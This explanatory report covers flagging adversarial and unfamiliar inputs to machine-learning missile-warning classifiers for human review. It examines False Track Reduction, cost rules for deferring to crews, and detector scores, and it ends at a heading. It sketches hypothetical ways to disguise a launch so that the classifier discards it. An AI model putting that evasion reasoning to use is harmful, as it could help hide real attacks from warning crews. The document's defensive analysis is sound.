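# Flagging adversarial and unfamiliar inputs to nuclear warning classifiers for human review

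## What does a warning classifier do, and what is a suspicious input?

A missile-warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and crews that a state uses to try to learn, within minutes, whether someone has fired missiles at it. A land-based intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. A leader of a nuclear-armed state who wants the option of acting before it lands must decide within that time, based largely on the warning system's reports.

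Most of what the sensors pick up is harmless. Sorting it is repetitive, high-volume work, well suited to machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from past examples instead of a programmer's instructions. Such software has two known weaknesses. People can deliberately alter an input to make the software get it wrong, and the software can also make mistakes on events unlike its past examples. Some researchers propose detecting these suspicious cases and handing them to people, instead of trying to build software that gets them all right. How much that would help in nuclear warning depends on where in the warning chain the software is used and who reviews its mistakes.

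### From launch to operator

When a missile launches from a silo in Eurasia, its motor burns for a few minutes, and infrared satellites high above the equator detect the heat. The main American satellites for this job form the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). An older series, the Defense Support Program, worked alongside them until the Space Force retired its last two satellites in September 2026 (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026). Relay stations pass the data to a control station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron there has to detect missiles while their motors still burn, and to analyse and validate the data before sending them on (Space Operations Command, *Space Warning Squadrons*, 2022).

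One hot spot on one scan proves little, so software links successive detections that could belong to a single moving object into a series called a track. The object's speed, heading and altitude can be estimated from a track, but not from a single reading.

A person or a machine then has to decide what the track is. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a US Senate investigation by Hart and Goldwater (1980), described the traditional method, which compares the new infrared signature with signatures on file from earlier Soviet missiles. Other things on the ground and in the atmosphere can give off similar signatures, so the system has to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming the crews with irrelevant detections. The senators called that balance "a continuing problem".

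*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. The instruction, which newer rules may have replaced, divides warning into three steps. Detection means picking out real events, such as launches, from noise like the aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means working out which real events threaten the United States or its allies. Notification means passing the result to command centres. A program that separates real missile tracks from false ones belongs to detection, so its errors carry through to the later steps.

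People decide which missile reports the system sends out. On its regional side, which warns troops abroad, crews must take two separate actions to release a report in peacetime, though a site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), an official portrait of a Buckley officer, describes timelines that shrink from minutes to seconds once tracks start to fill the screens.

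A satellite detects the heat of a missile's burning motor, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Massachusetts detect a solid object in flight once the missile climbs into their view. Dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, and American procedure depends on it. Space Operations Command states that the satellites' output cannot provide unambiguous strategic warning on its own. Two satellites watching the same plume from different angles, which Hayes calls stereo coverage, help to locate the missile but do not count as dual phenomenology, because a heat source that resembles a missile to one infrared sensor may well resemble one to the other.

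Hart and Goldwater describe satellites detecting an intercontinental missile shortly after launch and the northern radars confirming it several minutes later. While the data remain ambiguous, duty officers at the main command posts confer. In 1980 these conferences had three levels: a missile display conference among duty officers, a threat assessment conference that brought in more senior people, and a missile attack conference that included the president. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four events in 1979 and the first half of 1980 reached the second level, and no event had ever reached the third.

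The radar check has gaps. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an American air-power think tank, warned that China and Russia were fielding low-flying hypersonic missiles that US ground radars cannot track in time to give warning. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, China's system probably lacks dual phenomenology, and Chinese experts are optimistic that artificial intelligence can tell real alarms from false ones. When a second kind of sensor is late or missing, the warning depends more on how the infrared track is classified.

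### Two ways to be wrong

A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening. For regional crews, Strategic Command's instruction calls the first error a "mission failure", meaning a qualifying missile event that an operator did not release, and the second a "false report", meaning a released event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria. Making the system more sensitive reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. Crews can adjust the balance, but according to the instruction "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

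In regional warning, commanders accept more false alarms in exchange for speed, because short-range missiles arrive quickly and a false alarm mostly sends soldiers to shelter for nothing. In nuclear warning, neither error is minor. A false alarm that passes every check could lead a president to fire on a country that has not attacked. A missed attack could be as bad. Hart and Goldwater noted that submarine-launched missiles, which arrive sooner than land-based ones, could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts that any response depends on.

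The later stages of the chain guard better against false tracks than against missed ones. The crew, the radars and the conferences each have a chance to reject a false track that the first stage passes. If the first stage drops a real track, however, nobody on the infrared side looks at it again. The radars may still find the missile, but minutes later, and perhaps not at all if it flies low.

### False Track Reduction

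The best-documented American attempt to put machine learning at this point in the chain is False Track Reduction, which the defence contractor Northrop Grumman developed for the Space Force. It is a warning classifier, a machine-learning model that labels sensor data as a missile launch or as something harmless. The project won an internal Space Force competition in 2022 and had a budget of $5.4 million. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, a Space Force release, says the project was needed because personnel tracked more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event.

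Together, those figures imply only five or six real events a month. Hayes cites a much higher count from a 2025 video, six to twenty missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley, which would be at least 180 a month even at one shift a day. The two counts come from different years and may cover different kinds of event, so the ratio of 1,200 to one is best read as a rough measure of how heavily false tracks outnumber real ones.

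The classifier examines dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, and sorts tracks into real and false as they arrive. Sodders reports that in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the classifier could cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real event. An undated company page, Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, gives a figure of 70%. With an 80% cut, the monthly load would fall from about 6,500 tracks to about 1,300, and a crew would still face about 240 false tracks for each real one.

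The more important half of the result is that no real events were discarded, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many of the 100,000 tracks were real, which Sodders does not report. If the study kept the operational ratio of 1,200 to one, only about 83 were real. A classifier that wrongly discarded 3.6% of real launches would still process 83 of them without an error about one time in twenty, so finding no errors in 83 launches rules out only miss rates above roughly 3.6%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the study had included 10,000 real tracks, finding no errors would lower that limit to about 0.03%. Both calculations assume that future launches resemble the ones in the study.

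An opponent would try to break that assumption. According to Northrop, the data came from operational archives, so the false tracks were ordinary events that had happened to resemble missiles in SBIRS data over the years. The study did not test the classifier against someone who knew how it worked and wanted it to fail. The 80% figure therefore measures the relief that crews could expect on a normal day, not how the classifier would perform under attack.

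Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the classifier labels false. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that the software removes them. John Stengel, the Northrop director in charge, told C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, that the system would still show operators a track that did not seem to be a real missile and let them decide. Removing these tracks would save operators more work than marking them, but it would also hide any real launch that the classifier had mislabelled, an error that operators could otherwise correct.

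The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025. In *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, Reim also gave 2025 as the date for operational use. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public information on whether the software entered service.

### Adversarial and unfamiliar inputs

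An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, an engineer could change how a rocket motor burns until the track's brightness and speed fall among those of harmless tracks in the archive. The missile would still fly, but the classifier would label it as noise. Someone could also control a ground fire so that it brightens and fades like a motor, and the classifier would mistake it for a launch. Both cases are hypothetical. A real missile with a dummy warhead is a deception but not an adversarial input to this classifier, because "launch" is the correct label for it.

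An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not represent, whether or not anyone produced it deliberately. For example, Stengel said that when a country modifies a weapon or introduces a new one, Northrop has to add it to the training scenarios so that the system can take account of it. Until then, the weapon is out of distribution. The change can also come from the warning system itself. Some of the routine conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted took place because technicians had repositioned or reconfigured sensors, which might make them yield unusual data. Readings from a new generation of satellites would likewise be out of distribution for a classifier trained on the previous one.

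Out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs overlap. A new missile with an unusual burn is out of distribution even if its designers only wanted more range, and it is also adversarial if they wanted to evade the classifier. A crew may not be able to tell from the track alone whether the design was adversarial, but with only minutes to decide, the difference hardly matters because the classifier's label is unreliable either way.

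A detector is a component that scores each input for suspiciousness, separately from the classifier's label. A simple one might compare every new track with the archive and give a high score to any track that resembles nothing in it. A score above a threshold chosen by the designers raises a flag, the signal that the input should not be left to the classifier. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, and a track climbs like a missile but flickers unlike any motor on file. The classifier labels it harmless, but the detector scores it at 0.97 and raises a flag. The system then abstains, meaning that it does not label the track and instead passes it to a fallback, here the human crew. The detector also flags some ordinary inputs, and the share of ordinary inputs it flags is called the false positive rate.

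A detector's flag is different from low confidence in the classifier. Stengel describes software that shows an operator a track that does not look quite like a missile, but that uncertainty comes from the same learned rules that produce the label. An adversarial input exploits those rules, and a well-made one can produce a wrong label with high confidence. A detector is therefore useful only to the extent that it can flag suspicious inputs when the classifier's confidence is high.

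### Procurement in 2026

Machine learning is spreading to other parts of the chain. The Space Force is replacing the SBIRS ground software with a system called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). Space Operations Command announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron, which develops new uses for infrared data, accepted FORGE's data processing on 23 September 2025. Sodders writes in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that FORGE should support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron by early 2027 and will let crews match a satellite detection with ground-radar data. The contractor SciTec says its FORGE processing uses AI and machine learning "throughout the stack" and greatly raises the system's sensitivity. Stengel told C4ISRNET that sensors produce more false tracks as they become more sensitive.

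New satellites are at an earlier stage. *Kratos completes SRR for US Space Force missile-warning programme* (Singsit, 2026) reported in November that the contractor Kratos had completed a system requirements review, an early check on what a system must do, for the Resilient Missile Warning and Tracking programme.

The request closest to the idea of flagging came from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the unit's solicitation for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", with responses due on 24 September. The software would fuse video, satellite imagery, radar and intelligence reports, and issue "confidence-scored alerts". It would have to display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The project covers space and missile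 threats, not only nuclear warning. The unit complains that existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current", which describes the out-of-distribution problem, but in the passages that Peck quotes it asks for a confidence score, not a separate score of suspiciousness. It also wants the alerts to work with an analyst in the loop, with a human supervising, or with full automation, which would leave no crew to review a flagged track.

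## Why hand suspicious inputs to people instead of making the classifier robust?

Robust classification tries to make a classifier label even suspicious inputs correctly. The alternative, detect-and-defer, uses a detector to warn a human crew when the classifier's answer is unreliable, so the classifier does not have to be right every time.

### The proposal in machine learning

Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, objected that much research on attacks assumed a classifier must put every input into a known category, when it could also decline to answer. They noted that published attacks on software that reads handwritten digits left some digits so speckled that "don't know" may be the most reasonable answer. They added that detecting an attack helps the operator even if nobody recovers the right label. For example, a self-driving car can pull over and wait for instructions,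 and a clinic can discard a doctored X-ray and take a new one.

A truly robust classifier, if someone could build one, would be more useful to a missile warning crew than a detector. The attacker produces the signal by firing a missile, and the defender badly needs the correct label. Miller and colleagues base their case for detection partly on a different situation, in which an attacker may alter an image from a private collection and submit it, so that no honest person is waiting for the correct label. They conclude that correct labels matter only when an honest party supplied the image and an honest party will receive the decision.

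The examples of safe actions only partly apply to a warning system. It has no equivalent of pulling onto the roadside, because ignoring a real missile and raising a false alarm are both dangerous. The X-ray example is closer. The satellites keep scanning and radars may observe the object some minutes later, so a crew that distrusts one reading can wait for another, though waiting uses up part of the half hour.

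The remaining argument is that classifiers are hard to make robust. One defence that Miller and colleagues review deletes random features of each input, hoping to remove the attacker's changes too. Even at its best on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a quarter of the attacks still succeeded, and the classifier became significantly less accurate on unaltered photographs. Researchers have built stronger defences since 2017, so that figure is weak evidence now. The trade-off matters more for missile warning, because the crew would have a less accurate classifier on every shift, while the attack might never come. A detector that flags suspicious tracks leaves the classifier's labels on all other tracks unchanged.

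Detecting an altered input also looks easier than classifying it correctly, because a detector doesn't have to recover the true label. Miller and colleagues conjectured that alterations too small for a person to see still leave traces that a machine can find, and their detector did better than earlier ones against three well-known attacks on small images. Theorists have since questioned whether detection is easier in principle.

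*Out of Distribution Detection*, a post for defence users from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, extends the idea to inputs that are merely unfamiliar. SEI wants intelligence software to flag unusual patterns for human analysts instead of forcing them into known categories. SEI also warns that every detection method assumes something about what normal data look like, that developers can rarely verify that assumption for all the conditions a system may meet, and that an adversary may design inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector. It therefore calls detection a "last line of defense", to come after rigorous testing and monitors for known failures. On this view, a developer should make the classifier as good as possible and then add a detector for the inputs it still mishandles.

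*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* makes a similar proposal for network security. It recommends that software agents trained to defend computer networks from an incomplete picture of them should detect situations they cannot handle and pass those to human experts.

### Human oversight is a broader demand

Much writing on nuclear weapons calls more generally for people to stay in control. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) quotes a 2025 pledge by US Strategic Command to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover missile warning, but it is unclear whether discarding one track among thousands counts as a critical action. A 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi was narrower,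 covering only the authorisation and execution of launches. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls that consensus encouraging but warns that it overshadows a less understood problem, false confidence in the information that reaches leaders.

Unlike a general pledge about who decides, detect-and-defer specifies which inputs a person must review and what triggers the review. Engineers can therefore test it by counting how many altered tracks and how many ordinary tracks the detector flags.

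How much a flag matters depends on the kind of human oversight. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, distinguish a human in the loop, who makes the final decision, from a human on the loop, who supervises while the system runs. They report that in February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, advocated having humans on the loop for nuclear missile detection to gain machine speed. A flag merely adds a warning if a person judges every track anyway, but it may be the only thing that prompts a supervisor to look at a particular track.

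NTI and others worry about the same failures that detect-and-defer addresses. Hruby and Miller describe spoofed data that could hide or imitate a launch, and recommend rigorous testing before use and continuous checking afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that adversarial examples could distort early-warning analysis. It proposes simulated attacks to see how the software and its operators behave, and separate tests of human oversight when operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is not enough when that person relies on machine assessments, and calls on governments to conduct independent safety reviews. These remedies apply to a whole programme and are much broader than flagging a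 single track.

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, comes closer to proposing such a detector. Drawing on work by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), she suggests that AI could check sensor readings for unusual patterns that point to faulty equipment or unreliable data, so that operators can recognise a warning caused by a broken sensor. This system would look for malfunction rather than deception.

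### When a review is worth its price

The simplest formal rule for declining to answer goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and the share of inputs it rejects. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) summarise the framework that followed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Each rejection has a fixed penalty c, an error has a penalty of 1, and the system should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. If the penalty for a review is a twentieth of the penalty for an error, the system answers when it is at least 95% confident and otherwise sends the input for review.

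In missile warning, the two kinds of error do unequal harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a missed missile carries a penalty of 1,000, a false alarm 100 and a review by the crew 1, and that the crew is always right. Let p be the probability that a track is a real missile. Labelling it harmless then carries an average penalty of 1,000 × p, because the label is wrong with probability p. Labelling it a missile carries an average penalty of 100 × (1 − p), and a review carries a penalty of 1 whatever p is.

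If p is the probability that a track is a missile, the expected loss is 1,000 × p for labeling it harmless, 100 × (1 − p) for labeling it a missile, and 1 for a review. A review has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.001 and 0.99, so the system should abstain in that range. For a track with p = 0.02, the expected loss is 20 for the harmless label, 98 for the missile label and 1 for a review. A classifier that can't abstain would label that track harmless, because it switches to "missile" only when p is above about 0.09, and its expected loss would be twenty times that of a review.

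The upper limit matters little in American practice, because a crew already checks a missile report before releasing it. The lower limit decides which tracks nobody looks at, and it falls as the harm from a miss grows. If a miss is as bad as a million extra reviews rather than a thousand, the limit falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. The classifier may then discard a track only if it correctly estimates that the chance of a missile is below one in a million. The consequences of a miss in nuclear warning are extremely severe, which limits what a classifier can safely discard.

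The expected cost of a review also depends on who does it. If the crew misjudges one track in ten, whether or not the track is a missile, that cost rises from 1 to 11 + 90 × p. Abstaining then has the lowest expected cost only when p is between about 0.012 and 0.47. Below that range, the crew's mistakes do more harm than the review prevents, and above it, the crew dismisses too many real warnings. The case for handing over a track therefore depends on the crew's accuracy, which Chow's fixed cost leaves out.

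### Learning to defer

Mozannar and Sontag build that claim into training. Their method, learning to defer, trains a classifier, which labels inputs, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or a human expert should answer each one. The total error is the chance that the classifier keeps an input and gets it wrong, plus the chance that the rejector passes an input to the expert and the expert gets it wrong. They prove that this error is smallest when the rejector defers every input on which the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess.

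In symbols, with x for the input, y for its possible labels, Y for the true label and M for the expert's answer, the system defers when

max over y of P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x).

Suppose the classifier is 90% confident about each of two tracks. Crews judge tracks like the first correctly 95% of the time, but tracks like the second only 80%. The system should send the first track to the crew and leave the second to the classifier. Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, so the system has to treat both tracks alike.

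Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier, and training favours that output on examples the expert labelled correctly. The classifier has to be trained together with the rejector, the function that decides when to defer. In one of their constructed examples, an expert labels a large group of cases perfectly, while a small group is easy for a simple classifier. A classifier trained alone on all the cases does badly on both groups. One trained with the rejector learns the small group and leaves the rest to the expert.

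The strongest reason to defer is that the expert may know things the classifier does not, which Mozannar and Sontag call side-information. A warning crew has plenty of it. Agahi argues that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat takes an understanding of the political and military situation that AI may lack. But that understanding helps more in judging whether a country would attack today than in the classifier's task of judging whether a flickering heat source is a rocket. Crews may also have information about the object itself, such as a second sensor's view, but software can use some of that too. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a system at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) that fuses data from more than 300 sensors. The crew's advantage shrinks as the classifier receives more of the same information.

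Human reviewers may also be unable to classify a suspicious input, a difficulty that is often easy to miss in image research. Miller and colleagues describe a successful attack as one that makes the classifier disagree with a consensus of human observers. That definition suits photographs, where the correct label is whatever people agree the picture shows. But whether an infrared track comes from a missile doesn't depend on what people agree, and a crew looking at an unusual brightness curve may be no better able than the software to identify its source.

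Hruby and Miller warn that a reviewer may find it hard to notice an error in AI-produced warning data, or to work out an independent answer, in the time available. Reviewers can also get worse at reviewing. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, that operators may stop examining an AI system's output critically after long, regular use. A classifier that filters out routine false tracks could make this worse, because the crew would lose daily practice at judging tracks and see only the strange ones.

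Learning to defer also needs examples of the expert's decisions. McDonnell and colleagues point out that crises and wars are rare, so most data for nuclear AI systems come from peacetime. A rejector trained on those records could estimate how well crews handle solar glare on a quiet night, but it would have little basis for estimating how well they handle a disguised launch during a war, when a good estimate matters most.

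### The probability comes from the model under attack

All of these rules rely on p, or a similar number, from the model, and an attacker tries to make that number wrong. Suppose an undisguised missile would get p = 0.6, which is within the range for review. Its designers change how the motor burns until the classifier gives 0.0005. Chow's rule, applied correctly to this false estimate, labels the track harmless because 0.0005 is below the limit of 0.001. The expected loss is half a unit, but the actual loss is 1,000.

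An attacker can keep a track from the crew by pushing p anywhere below the limit, even if the classifier remains unsure what the track is. Lowering the limit helps against clumsy attacks, but it also sends more ordinary tracks to people, and a better attack can push p lower still.

A separate detector helps because it supplies a reason to doubt p that does not come from p. Suppose one flag in a hundred marks a manipulated track, and half of all manipulated tracks are missiles. A flagged track with p = 0.0005 then has a real probability of about 0.0055 of being a missile, nearly all of it from the one-in-a-hundred chance of manipulation. The expected loss is 5.5 units from hiding the track and 1 unit from reviewing it, so review is worthwhile even though 99 flags in 100 are false positives.

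Because a miss is so much worse than a review, a detector can be wrong most of the time and still be worth having, which is the best argument for detect-and-defer in nuclear warning. But the argument depends on how often a flag marks manipulation and how often manipulation hides a missile. There is no public archive of real attacks on warning classifiers from which to estimate these two numbers, so designers would have to guess. The calculation also assumes that the detector flags the manipulated input. If the detector relies on the same learned features as the classifier, one disguise may defeat both.

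### Show it, escalate it or hide it

After flagging a track, the system can show it to the crew with a warning, treat it as a possible threat and alert more senior people, or hide it as bad data. The choices compare as follows, using the losses from the example above.

| What the system does with a flagged track | Cost if the track is harmless | Cost if it is a real missile |
|---|---|---|
| Shows it to the crew with a warning | 1 | 1, plus 1,000 if the warning leads the crew to dismiss it |
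| Treats it as a possible threat | 100 | 0 |
| Hides it | 0 | 1,000 |

If a harmless track is flagged by mistake, the crew loses only the time it takes to review it. A mistaken flag on a real missile that the classifier had correctly recognised is more dangerous, because the crew sees a correct warning with a note casting doubt on it and may hesitate. A writer for the defence commentary site War on the Rocks examines a stronger version of such a note, an algorithm that could give decision-makers compelling evidence that a nuclear alert is false. It might calm them during a genuine false alarm, but an attacker who could make a real attack look like a false alarm would benefit from the same advice.

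Treating every flagged track as a possible threat protects against disguised missiles but turns each false positive into a false alarm. With these losses, escalating a track is better than hiding it only when the probability p of a real threat is above about 0.09, and better than reviewing it only when p is above 0.99. A flag alone would rarely justify putting p above either threshold. Escalating every flag would also let an outsider cause alarms just by producing something odd.

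If the system hid flagged tracks instead of sending them to people, a missile's designers would no longer need to imitate solar glare. They would only need to make the track look strange enough for the system to discard it. Engineers could still have sensible reasons to hide these tracks. Most strange readings come from glitches, and a system of the kind that Agahi describes, which recognises unreliable sensor data, could be extended to suppress them. This would save reviewers work on ordinary days.

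The conflicting accounts of what False Track Reduction does with tracks it labels false match two of these options. Anita McCorvey, whose Space Systems Command team proposed the project, told Sodders that "eliminating non-relevant data" is essential during a conflict. She wanted to cut what operators have to read until "all they have to do is make the final decision". Her account implies that the system hides these tracks, while Stengel's account to C4ISRNET implies that it shows them with a warning. Neither suggests automatic escalation.

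Both could be accurate. The software might hide tracks it confidently labels false and show operators the doubtful ones. An 80% cut in false tracks is easier to explain if the software does this than if operators still see everything. Such filtering would be Chow's rule, with the classifier's own confidence as p.

How safe the software would be on an ordinary day depends on how much harm a miss would do. If the true miss rate were as high as 3.6%, the upper limit for a study with few real tracks, the software would hide 960 false tracks and 0.036 of a real one for every real event, or about one missile in 27,000 hidden tracks. Hiding them is clearly worthwhile only if a miss is less harmful than the burden of 27,000 reviews, and few people would judge a missed nuclear attack to be that minor. Even that limit on the miss rate doesn't hold if an attacker is disguising launches. If the software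 confidently labeled a disguised launch "false", the launch would never reach the screen, and neither account mentions a separate detector that could put it back.

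## How does a detector decide that an input is suspicious?

A separate detector could send a launch that the classifier has labeled harmless to a human reviewer, but only if it gives the track a high enough score. Designers choose how to compute that score based on which inputs they want to catch. A measure of unfamiliarity could catch a missile that nobody has flown before. A track that someone has altered to resemble solar glare may look familiar, so the detector needs another sign, such as a change in the classifier's label when software smooths the track slightly.

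Almost all of this research uses neural networks that classify photographs. A neural network passes its input through layers of arithmetic with settings learned in training. The worked examples below apply the same arithmetic to invented tracks.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, which engineers call a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If fᵢ(x) is the logit of class i for input x, the probability of class y is

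p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)).

The simplest detector flags an input when the largest of these probabilities is low. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this score a classic choice. It takes almost no extra computation because the classifier already produces the probabilities.

Softmax probability can miss a strange input because it depends only on the differences between logits. For example, a classifier might sort tracks into missile, solar glare and ground fire. An ordinary glare track produces the logits 1, 9 and 0, and a strange track produces −4, 3 and −6. Softmax gives glare a probability of 99.95% for the first track and 99.90% for the second, because glare's logit is far above the others both times. But the network responded much more weakly to the second track, with a top logit of 3 instead of 9.

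Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information. In its simplest form, the energy of an input is

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)).

The ordinary glare track has an energy of −9.0 and the strange one −3.0, so a detector that flags high energy can separate them. Liu and colleagues show the same pattern in a pair of real photographs. They gave a network trained on CIFAR-10 a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The network's top probability was 0.99 for the house number and 1.0 for a familiar photograph, but the energies were −7.11 and −11.19, respectively.

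The energy score works because ordinary training lowers the energy of the training examples. The logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the top logit. On familiar inputs the energy tends to be lower and the top logit higher, so the two partly cancel and the top probability separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs less well. However, an unfamiliar input that happens to produce one very large logit also gets a low energy, so the detector doesn't flag it.

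Other detectors look one step earlier, at the network's internal features, the numbers in the layer just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of each class, in units of how much those features normally vary. Designers compute the average μ_c of each class c in the training data and a matrix Σ that describes the typical spread around those averages. For an input with features φ, the squared distance to class c is

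d_c(x) = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c),

and the score is the smallest d_c over all classes. If one feature normally varies by 1 and another by 10, and the two vary independently, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance in the first feature and only 0.25 in the second. A current version, Mahalanobis++, first scales every feature vector to the same length. Another common method skips the averages and measures the distance from an input to its nearest neighbours among stored training examples.

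*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) adds a refinement called VarRatio. The score is the logarithm of the input's distance to the nearest class minus the logarithm of the variance of its distances to all classes. An input about equally far from every class has a low variance, so it gets a high score.

Feature distances depend on which features the classifier learned to use. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested detectors on photographs of red skin lesions with ink marks, which were absent from the training data. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC, a measure of detection quality defined below, for red ink than for black ink. The red ink resembled the features the network had learned to use. By analogy, feature distances from a warning classifier that relies mostly on brightness might work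 poorly for detecting a track with a strange heading.

A more direct approach is to use a density model, which learns from the training data how probable each possible input is. The detector then flags improbable inputs. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found this unreliable for deep generative models, which are large networks trained to imitate their data. The method can fail because the most probable input may be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although a typical sequence has about 60. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would not flag 100 heads. Similarly, a density model might assign a higher probability to an unnaturally smooth brightness curve than to any real, flickering one.

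### Scores for altered inputs

One way to detect adversarial inputs is to train a second network to classify inputs as adversarial or normal. *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) divides detectors by whether they are trained on examples of attacks. Training on examples requires knowing the attacks in advance, and the resulting detector may miss new ones. In missile warning, the examples would have to come from simulation.

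Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, train a second classifier as a checker, which they call a verifier. It starts as a copy of the original, which then stays fixed. During training, an algorithm repeatedly alters images so that the original picks a chosen wrong label and the verifier loses the right one, and the verifier learns to recover the right label. In use, both networks see each input, and the suspicion score is

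A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the label that the original chose).

If the classifier labels a track as glare and the verifier gives glare a probability of only 0.3, the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The verifier can be less accurate than the original classifier, because the original's label stands unless the verifier gives it an unusually low probability. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, the verifier was right 85.7% of the time and the original classifier 93.4%.

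Many detectors of this type use the internal features of the classifier they protect. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) point out in *GraphRectify* that such a detector may stop working when engineers replace the classifier, because the new network's features mean something different. They propose a way to adapt the old detector to the new network. The Space Force would face this problem each time it retrained or replaced a warning classifier, for instance to suit new satellites.

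Statistical tests compare groups of inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the classifier's features for a batch of new images differ from its features for a reference set of ordinary ones. Earlier tests mostly used the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average positions of the two groups after a mathematical transformation. *USAD* instead compares how widely the features spread and how they respond to small random noise, because altered images tend to differ from ordinary ones in both respects.

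To set the threshold, the test pools the two groups, splits the pool at random many times and computes the difference for each split. If the batch is ordinary, the difference between the original groups should be similar to the random differences. The test raises an alarm when the original difference is larger than, say, 95% of the random ones, which limits false alarms to about 5%. Zhou and colleagues note that a harmless change in the data can also trigger an alarm.

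The test flags the whole batch without identifying the suspicious input, so it is poorly suited to missile warning. At the 6,500 tracks a month Sodders reported, a new track arrives about every seven minutes, so a batch of ten would take more than an hour to fill. An intercontinental missile lands in half that time. The system could test each new track together with the previous nine, but a single disguised missile would then make up only a tenth of the batch, and Zhou and colleagues tested no share of altered images below a fifth. The method would be better suited to a large attack that produced many altered tracks at once.

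Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, introduced, examines one input at a time and needs no second network. An adversarial alteration usually consists of small changes that work together to push the classifier towards a wrong label. Simplifying the input may erase these changes and leave the real content intact. Xu and colleagues simplify an image by reducing its number of shades, by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, or by averaging similar patches. The classifier then labels both the original and the simplified copy, and the score is the total difference between the two lists of probabilities:

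score(x) = Σ_c | p(c | x) − p(c | simplified x) |.

The score runs from 0, when the two lists are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain both times but chooses different labels. Because different simplifications undo different attacks, the detector tries several and keeps the highest score.

For a warning classifier with two classes, the simplified copy could be a track with a smoothed brightness curve. If the classifier gives "harmless" a probability of 0.97 on the original and 0.15 on the smoothed copy, each class's probability changes by 0.82, so the score is 1.64. But the flicker that smoothing removes may be what separates a real motor from a ground fire, in which case ordinary tracks would score high too. Engineers would need a simplification that changes the labels of ordinary tracks as little as possible.

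### From a score to a flag

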